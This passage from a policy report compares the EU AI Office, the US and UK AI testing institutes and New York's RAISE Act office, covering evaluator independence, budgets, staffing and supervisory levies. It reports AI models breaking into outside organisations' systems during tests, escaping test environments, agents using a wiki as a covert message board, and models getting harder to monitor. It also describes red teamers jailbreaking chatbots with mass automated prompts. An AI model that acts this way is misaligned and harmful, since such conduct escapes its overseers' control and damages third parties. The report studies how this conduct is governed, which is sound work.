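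Several of its questions bear on the problems METR had at Anthropic. These include how long evaluators should stay, what they can publish, on what grounds a developer can redact a report, and whether the report should indicate if the redacted material affects its conclusions. A clear rule on the last point would have helped readers of METR's heavily redacted October assessment.

### Experts with ties to developers

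Christoph thinks the pool of independent evaluators is even smaller than the office's own team. An evaluator proves its skill mainly by having tested frontier models, and until August 2026 it needed the developers' consent for any access deeper than what they sell. The most qualified evaluators are therefore likely to have worked closely with the companies they would examine. A university laboratory that has never had access to a model without its safeguards might be fully independent but miss the main problem.

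The July workshop had a similar difficulty. The office chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models, and they commented on the system that could later score them, including its criteria for financial and management independence. They were probably the best people to ask, but they also had an interest in how the system was designed.

Rules about payment would not make evaluators fully independent, since even an unpaid evaluator such as METR depends on developers for access. The AI Office could largely solve the access problem by appointing the evaluator under Article 92, because a developer that refused access would then risk a fine. If the office also paid the evaluator, the evaluator would not depend on the developer for money, but the payment would have to come from the office's small budget.

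Familiarity and the hope of a later job are harder to deal with. The call for the January workshop mentions cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators. Both make sense, but they reduce the number of available experts, who are already scarce. Suppose the panel's 60 experts were divided evenly among four kinds of risk, and two thirds of each group of 15 had worked for or with a particular developer. A strict rule excluding them would leave five people to assess each risk for that developer, and fewer if any were ill or busy.

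The voting record of the FDA's outside advisers gives the office good reason to ask about such ties. But excluding everyone who has them would leave it with too few experts. A more workable rule would bar experts from cases involving a company that recently paid or employed them, and require the office to publish their other ties alongside the findings.

### The first requests for information

The office first requested information under Article 91 on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) gives the same date. Later dates in other reports mostly reflect when the news came out. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, appeared on 26 August and places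 the requests in that week. The Commission confirmed the requests at a briefing on 1 September, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

The requests covered copyright and safety. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, in many cases because they had published no proper summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. On safety, the office asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not say how many companies received the safety questions, so the figure of 30 is a poor measure of how widely the office is checking safety.

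At first the office wrote mainly to companies it had no informal contact with. In September, the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. Both companies had disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had reached the systems of three organisations.

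By mid-October the office had sent requests to both companies. It had decided that the documents they provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. In November the Commission was asking for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

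The office may not have clear authority over the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and lawyers have contested the Act's reach, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Under the narrower reading, companies could withhold evidence from the accidents that show whether their risk assessments were sound.

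Bloomberg also reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not published those replies, or the replies from the companies it wrote to in August.

A smaller case shows how much the office relies on companies to report their own incidents. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been using a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, declined to say when the report arrived.

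### The Commission's reply to its critics

When asked on 11 September whether the Act gave the Commission the means to deal with such incidents, Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

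That reply concerns legal power, which few critics dispute. Virkkunen gave a more relevant reply when Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on models such as Mythos. She pointed to the safety unit's technical staff and ENISA's support, and said that from August model providers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

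The lack of fines so far is weak evidence against the Commission. When it began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but issued no fines in the first year. Christoph notes that it had more staff then and long experience of competition law. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would come about as quickly as those first platform cases.

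Critics have a stronger case on verification. In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations, along with researchers and members of the European Parliament, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked for the capacity to check such claims, including those about computing use and evaluation results. The known requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents that the companies had already made public, and the Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92. The Commission can reasonably answer that it is recruiting and that ENISA has begun testing.

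## The American and British AI testing institutes: expertise without legal power

The AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, but only about 40 people there examine the most advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) employs more than twice as many technical staff but has no legal power over developers. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, also lacks legal power and is much smaller. Both countries set up their institutes in November 2023, and the institutes test unreleased models only with the developers' consent.

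Taxpayers fund the two institutes, so neither has to please fee-paying companies. But each depends on developers for access to models, and on politicians for its budget, leaders and freedom to publish.

### Money and staff

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Congress appropriated up to $10 million of it. The other $5 million was half of a loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund that covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless something replaces the loan, CAISI has a third less to spend in fiscal 2027, which began in October.

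The British AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it has almost six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff. The claim about money holds up. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate:

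£66 million × 1.34 ≈ $88.5 million

$88.5 million ÷ $15 million ≈ 5.9

Without the loan, the British budget is nearly nine times CAISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, counts only the $10 million and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British one. The British figure also covers work other than testing. UK AISI has over £15 million in research grants to give out, but even if it paid all of that in one year, the rest of its budget would be about 4.6 times CAISI's with the loan included. UK AISI also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, presumably on top of the £66 million.

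Transformer gives no headcount for CAISI, but IFP's cost model allows a rough check. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, adds 10% for overheads, and then adds contracts and computing worth 18% of the subtotal:

$15 million ÷ (1.10 × 1.18 × $350,000) ≈ 33 people

That is about a third of the British technical staff, so the second half of the claim is plausible too. The last row of the table assumes 30 new models a year and 30% of staff time, as in the earlier estimate for the AI Office.

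| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $15 million | $88.5 million |
| Staff | About 33 (estimate) | Over 100 (technical) |
| Funding per person | $450,000 | Up to $885,000 |
| Hours per new model | 690 | 2,080 |

The AI Office's safety unit, at 830 hours, falls between the two but much closer to CAISI.

Salaries do not explain why Britain spends almost twice as much per person. UK AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). IFP's model assumes $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. The extra British money must go largely on grants, computing and outside help. On IFP's assumptions, CAISI would have only about $1 million a year for computing. At list prices, 1,000 runs of a task that takes a model all day could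 cost $600,000, so CAISI could afford one such test a year. It could do more if developers let it use their models for free, as they do for METR, but it would then owe them another favour.

The funding gap is likely to widen. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, that would raise its annual funding to £106 million, more than nine times what CAISI had in 2026.

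### What the tests have found

UK AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, showed The New York Times how it could get past a chatbot's safeguards. The chatbot refused to help make a biological weapon until the team sent it thousands of automated prompts, and then it gave detailed instructions. The team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It gives the results to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back.

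Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Companies have little reason to invent faults in their own products, so the cards are good evidence that the institute catches things the developers' testers missed. They are less reliable as a full record of what the institute found, because developers decide what to include.

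Reports of vulnerabilities are also easy to trust, because one successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail. An unsuccessful attack may mean either that the safeguard was strong or that the testers ran out of time. Outsiders therefore need to know much more about UK AISI's methods when it reports that a model seems safe than when it reports a vulnerability.

The institute also measures what models can do. It found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model.

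None of the system cards that Transformer names credits CAISI with finding a vulnerability, but CAISI may have found some and reported them only to the companies and other agencies. It had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) counts more than 40 evaluations by June 2026 and describes them as published. Many probably were not, because CAISI tests models before their release and companies are unlikely to have wanted those results made public.

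The British count was more than 30 models by March 2026, according to the annual report of the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). Comparing the two totals reveals little about either institute, because an evaluation can range from one benchmark that a single engineer runs in a week to months of work by a team.

CAISI has made up for some of its lack of staff by working with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses. They signed a research agreement in February 2025, and Scale published their first joint benchmark 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, chemistry, and the benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The questions stay private so that developers cannot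 train models on them. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate. They usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale says it could build similar tests in any field the government wants, which would save CAISI years of work but make it dependent on a supplier that hopes to sell it more tests.

### CAISI in 2026

The Commerce Department had already renamed the institute once, in June 2025, when it dropped the word "Safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). CAISI kept testing, although many people had expected it to switch to promoting the industry.

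In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House had him removed after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Burns's background posed a conflict of interest because CAISI tests Anthropic's models, but the department knew about it when it chose him, and he could have left decisions about Anthropic to a colleague. His removal showed CAISI's staff that the White House could dismiss a director within days for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

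Chris Fall took over, and on 5 May CAISI announced more agreements with developers. Fall called independent measurement "essential" to understanding frontier AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements gave CAISI access to more models. Later that month the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, so outsiders could no longer read what it had said about the terms.

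On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI could continue testing and share its results within the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

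Some results could help attackers and should stay secret, but the halt also covered evaluations like those CAISI had published of DeepSeek's Chinese models, which anyone can download and test. Readers of those reports could examine CAISI's methods and judge its staff's competence. CAISI has published no new assessments since June. That month, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. CAISI's published work had been one of the few ways to answer such doubts with evidence.

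Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) supported the National Security Agency's role and argued mostly that publication would help the United States compete. He said that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI had used its reports to warn businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He did not argue that the public needs the reports to check on American developers or on CAISI itself. Members of Congress asked again in August, and in November the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing.

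That summer the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic, but Transformer attributes it to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and the results apparently had little influence.

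Export controls involve trade and foreign policy as well as safety, so a testing centre should not expect to decide them. It matters more whether the people who did decide had read and understood its results. In the aducanumab case, senior FDA officials overrode their own experts, but outsiders could later read what the statisticians had written. For Mythos and Fable, the public cannot tell whether CAISI's tests supported the controls, counted against them or had no bearing on them.

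Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also became CAISI's acting director. On 29 September Trump ordered that the term "Super Intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It received no additional staff, money or powers with the change. The new name may have made the centre slightly harder to follow, since its records are now under three names.

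The White House had meanwhile taken a larger part in running the centre. This began in about April, when Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage CAISI jointly, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. If the centre has about 33 people, those three are nearly a tenth of its staff.

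On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Some critics feared that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

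Both could be right. The centre's results had so little influence on the Mythos decision that it might gain a good deal from being closer to the people who make such decisions. But under an informal arrangement, there is no rule about who may change a finding, and as long as the centre publishes nothing, nobody outside would notice a change.

These events fit political control better than regulatory capture. There is no public evidence that anyone altered a result or that developers asked for the halt to publication, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the week before the halt became known. But companies can benefit from a weak tester even if they did not lobby for one. If the White House can silence an agency for security reasons, it could later do so for commercial reasons.

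### How Britain gets access

Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that UK AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, even though companies had agreed to this at a summit the previous November. DSIT's 2026 annual report states that the institute now has access agreements with the major frontier developers. It gained that access without any new law, which is probably the best evidence for the voluntary approach.

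The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how developers train their top models, but the institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both can be true if companies explain their general methods and withhold the details, which a reviewer sometimes needs to interpret a test result.

A developer can also, without penalty, refuse a test or release a model before the institute has finished. When asked in Parliament whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied in July 2025 that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Parallel Parliament also records another minister giving much the same answer that October.

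In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach (Westminster Brief). Her criticism is fair to the policy but less fair to the testers, because the institute concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and had little reason to look for this problem. Even if the institute had found the problem, it could only have told the company.

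*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. One reason for caution is that a company may show a research partner things it would hide from an enforcer. Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Mythos when the AI Office could not yet demand it, which lends this argument some support. But the argument gets weaker as the stakes rise, because a developer has most reason to withhold evidence that could delay a launch.

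### Independence from ministers

UK AISI is part of a government department, DSIT, and has no more formal protection from politicians than CAISI does. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to break up DSIT. The peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, long enough for about three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. The institute has since received its extra funding, so the reorganisation has not reduced its funding so far.

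The AI Security Institute also continues to publish, though it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. One of its recent studies found that leading open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute also releases some of its testing software, including Inspect, so other researchers can check its methods even when they cannot see every result.

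In November the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the risks of AI that helps build its own successors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee and asked the institute to publish it.

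CAISI has had far less influence in public. Still, the letter is a fairly easy test of independence, because its warning supported Burnham's own plan for an international agreement on AI. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed ministers or a company they hoped would invest in Britain. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but he did not turn the warning into an obligation.

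### Testers who used to work for developers

Both institutes recruit from the companies whose models they test, and people who have built safeguards know where they tend to fail. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team, and other senior scientists at the institute have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

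Testers may also own shares in their former employer. Ian Hogarth, a co-founder of UK AISI and now its chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Ignoring dilution, a $10,000 stake would have grown to more than $2 million at that valuation. A tester who kept even a small stake would have a strong reason to want the company's next launch to go smoothly.

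Selling shares addresses financial conflicts of interest but not the friendships and shared beliefs through which Kwak's cultural capture works. Future jobs are also a concern. Some staff gave up pay packages worth millions and call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", and many will presumably return to industry. The FDA's revolving door raises the same worry, with two differences. AI companies pay far more than the government does, and there are only a handful of them, so a tester is much more likely than an FDA reviewer to end up working for a company whose product they have examined.

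There is little sign that these ties have made UK AISI lenient, since it keeps finding faults in models made by its leaders' former employers. That is some reassurance about the findings it publishes, but not about those it keeps private. Both institutes could publish their staff's shareholdings and recent employers, and keep staff from testing the models of a company they have just left. METR handled a similar conflict by having a colleague without the conflict review the work.

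Institutional ties are harder to manage in this way. UK AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Microsoft back UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making models behave as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Their money does not fund tests of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered up to £200 million in model credits to a separate government biosecurity laboratory. That is about three times UK AISI's annual budget, although the credits cost the companies much less to provide than their list price. None of this support pays the testers directly, but it gives the wider government a reason to stay on good terms with companies that UK AISI may need to criticise.

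### Proposals to enlarge CAISI

Most proposals to strengthen CAISI begin with its budget. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June 2026, would raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a procedural rule barred them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. Transformer reports that a provision overriding state AI laws lost the bill most Democrats' support and left it with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The president requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027.

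IFP estimated how much funding CAISI would need to do the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. With $26 million a year, it could run basic tests and set basic standards. With $84 million, it could do everything in the plan, including frequent testing of foreign models.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes a larger institute called "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Much of the setup cost presumably comes from the plan for a highly secure computing centre. Some tests require the government to hold a copy of the model, and FAS warns that without such a centre, foreign states might steal it. The centre might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, but the secure facility would take a long time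 to build.

The staff figures below come from the same cost formula as before, except for the FAS plan's own estimate.

| Proposal | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 funding | $15 million | 33 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | 57 |
| President's request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP, full version | $84 million | 185 |
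| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million | 220 |
| FAS, "CAISI+" | $67–155 million | 80–150 (technical) |

FAS budgets $840,000 to $1 million for each technical employee, roughly what Britain spends. If that figure is more accurate for testing frontier models, IFP's full version would support closer to 100 people than 185. The $20 million bill would pay for at most about 11 more people, and on the assumptions above it would raise the time available for each new model from 690 hours to about 920.

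The administration could find much of the money without waiting for Congress. IFP points out that NIST has about $1.1 billion for core research and can redirect roughly 70% of it. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could help fund NIST's work. The foundation might attract specialists whom federal salaries cannot, but if developers contributed, CAISI would take on the financial dependence on industry that it has so far avoided.

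Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Transformer adds that CAISI might lack the authority to do its job even with British levels of funding, because no developer or federal official is legally required to listen to it.

The British experience only partly supports this reply. UK AISI has no more legal authority than CAISI, yet with six times the money it finds faults that developers then try to fix, and its warnings reach the prime minister. Money evidently helps, at least where the government wants to hear the results. But more money has not let UK AISI see how models are trained or delay a release, and it would not let CAISI do so either. FAS suggests that the White House study whether a larger centre needs the power to demand access to models and information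 about incidents. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license private auditors, but developers would not have to follow the auditors' advice.

The AI Security and Innovation Act might do more for CAISI's independence than for its budget. It would write the centre's duties into law for the first time, which would make the centre harder for an administration to abolish and might reassure specialists thinking of joining. It also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST and giving it more authority. But a legal mandate would not have saved Burns's job or kept the assessments public. To do both, Congress would also have to limit the White House's power to dismiss the director and require the centre to publish whatever it can safely release.

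## Who should pay for AI review: New York's new office, supervisory levies and private auditors

Taxpayers fund the American and British testing institutes and the EU's AI Office. From 1 January 2027 New York will charge AI developers for the office that supervises them, much as the FDA charges drug companies. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act puts the office in the Department of Financial Services, which already bills banks and insurers for their supervision.

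### What New York's office will receive

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The final text requires five kinds of document from them.

| Document | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
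| Safety framework | Reviewed at least once a year | The public, with redactions |
| Report on a new model | By the time of release | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | The office and any agencies it shares them with |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 72 hours | The office and any agencies it shares them with |
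| Disclosure statement naming owners and contacts | Every two years | The office (the public sees who has filed) |

The quarterly summaries cover how companies use their most capable models themselves, which the public rarely sees. The office gets only a summary of the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This is far less than the Model Report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice provide. The act doesn't require test logs or access to the model. It requires the office to review developers' incident reports, but doesn't expressly require it to review the summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, suggests that companies consider negotiating a schedule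 with fewer summaries.

The office can write rules that require more information, and it could probably use them to ask for the results behind a summary. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's law gives its agency no such broad power.

The office may receive few incident reports. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Under New York's definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft federal bill, would drop the injury condition. Under New York's law, if an incident puts someone in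 imminent danger, the developer must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the developer must still report to the office within 72 hours.

State public-records law does not apply to the incident reports or the summaries. Starting in 2028, the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year. With perhaps ten companies reporting, readers could often guess which one was involved, so the office may have to leave out most of the useful detail.

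### California's emergency office

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same computing threshold, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. The two states also require identical frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's confidential summaries and incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents. SB 53 doesn't charge developers for the office's work on these filings or specify how many specialists it should have.

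In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for independently auditing the safety of AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). StateScoop also cites a survey in which 75% of state technology officials called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The survey covered how states manage their own use of AI, but the offices that review developers will compete for many of the same people.

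*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's act already lets the office pass reports to other government bodies. One expert's review could then serve several states, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

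### Staff and money in New York

The Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT) will administer the act. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, described it as a stand-alone office supported by the Department of Financial Services, with a remit covering digital safety in general. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September, little more than three months before the law takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

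The department has built specialist teams before. Harris (2025) told legislators at the *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget* that the department had hired more than 25 experts to oversee the companies that manage prescription drug benefits, and more than 60 people to oversee virtual currency. A team of 60 would be larger than the EU AI Office's safety unit.

DIGIT can also get help from elsewhere in the state. The attorney general has created a unit to enforce the act and provide technical expertise, though it also handles online scams, chatbots and intimate images. The state is putting $55 million into a new AI research centre at Binghamton, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The centre's researchers will study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul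 establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

The act requires the department to charge large developers "in pro rata shares" for the full cost of administering it. A company that hasn't paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The department funds all its other work in a similar way. Harris said it relies entirely on charges to the more than 3,000 companies it regulates and gets nothing from the state's general fund.

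That record shows that industry funding doesn't guarantee capacity. By Harris's account, the department was underfunded and understaffed in 2021, with backlogs of several years, even though companies were paying for it. Harris took over that year, and new leaders tend to be critical of what they inherit. The state also spends some of the money on other programmes, including firefighter training and health screening for newborns. The RAISE Act ties its charge to the cost of running the act, but lacks anything like the FDA's spending triggers to protect the office's budget.

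It also does not specify what "pro rata" means. Under IFP's cost formula, employing 60 people would cost about $27 million a year. Ten developers paying equal shares would owe $2.7 million each. If the department set shares by revenue, a company with 40% of the group's total revenue would owe $10.9 million and one with 1% would owe about $270,000.

### What 160 reviewers would cost

A national or European unit would need more people. Pour Demain's target for the EU was 160. The table uses the earlier assumption that ten developers each release three models a year, and the staff costs from IFP and FAS.

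| Cost per person | Annual budget | Per developer | Per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $454,000 (IFP) | $73 million | $7.3 million | $2.4 million |
| $840,000 (FAS, low) | $134 million | $13.4 million | $4.5 million |
| $1 million (FAS, high) | $160 million | $16 million | $5.3 million |

Under the FAS estimates, the charge per model is close to the $4.6 million the FDA will collect for a drug application in fiscal 2027. Equal shares would be hard on the smallest developers, because $16 million would be about 3% of revenue for a company just over New York's threshold, compared with about 0.03% for one with $50 billion in revenue.

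### Dividing the cost by formula

The EU already has a levy of this kind for very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission estimates what it will cost to supervise them in the coming year and divides the total in proportion to each service's average monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year:

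fee = the smaller of (total cost × the service's users ÷ all services' users) and (0.05% × the company's net income)

If the cap reduces one company's fee, the others make up the difference as far as their own caps allow. A company that made a loss pays nothing. Meta objected that a loss-making platform with many users can require a lot of supervision, which its competitors then pay for.

Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. The Commission had put its method for counting users in those individual decisions. The court ruled that the method was an essential part of the fee calculation and so belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The court did not object to making platforms pay for their supervision, and it kept the fees in force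 for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the error.

American courts apply different rules, but New York could avoid a similar dispute by defining "pro rata" in a regulation before it sends the first bill.

The EU formula would suit AI developers badly. Suppose three of the ten made $100 billion each in profit, and the other seven made losses because they had spent so much on computing. The most the formula could raise is:

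3 × 0.05% × $100 billion = $150 million

That is $10 million short of the budget for 160 people at $1 million each, and three companies would pay all of it. User numbers are also a poor guide to how much review a developer needs, because a model that a company uses only internally has no outside users but may need the most checking.

Spending on AI development would be a better basis. New York legislators have proposed a second law that would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, including companies with no public product (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act also uses development spending in its thresholds, so companies would have to calculate the figure under either bill anyway.

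### Charging for each model

Neither the RAISE Act nor the FRONTIER Act charges developers a fee for each model. The federal bill has a fee that covers only the cost of registering developers. With a per-model fee, revenue would rise and fall with the number of new files, as it does with the FDA's application fee. A company that released one model a year would pay much less than one that released six.

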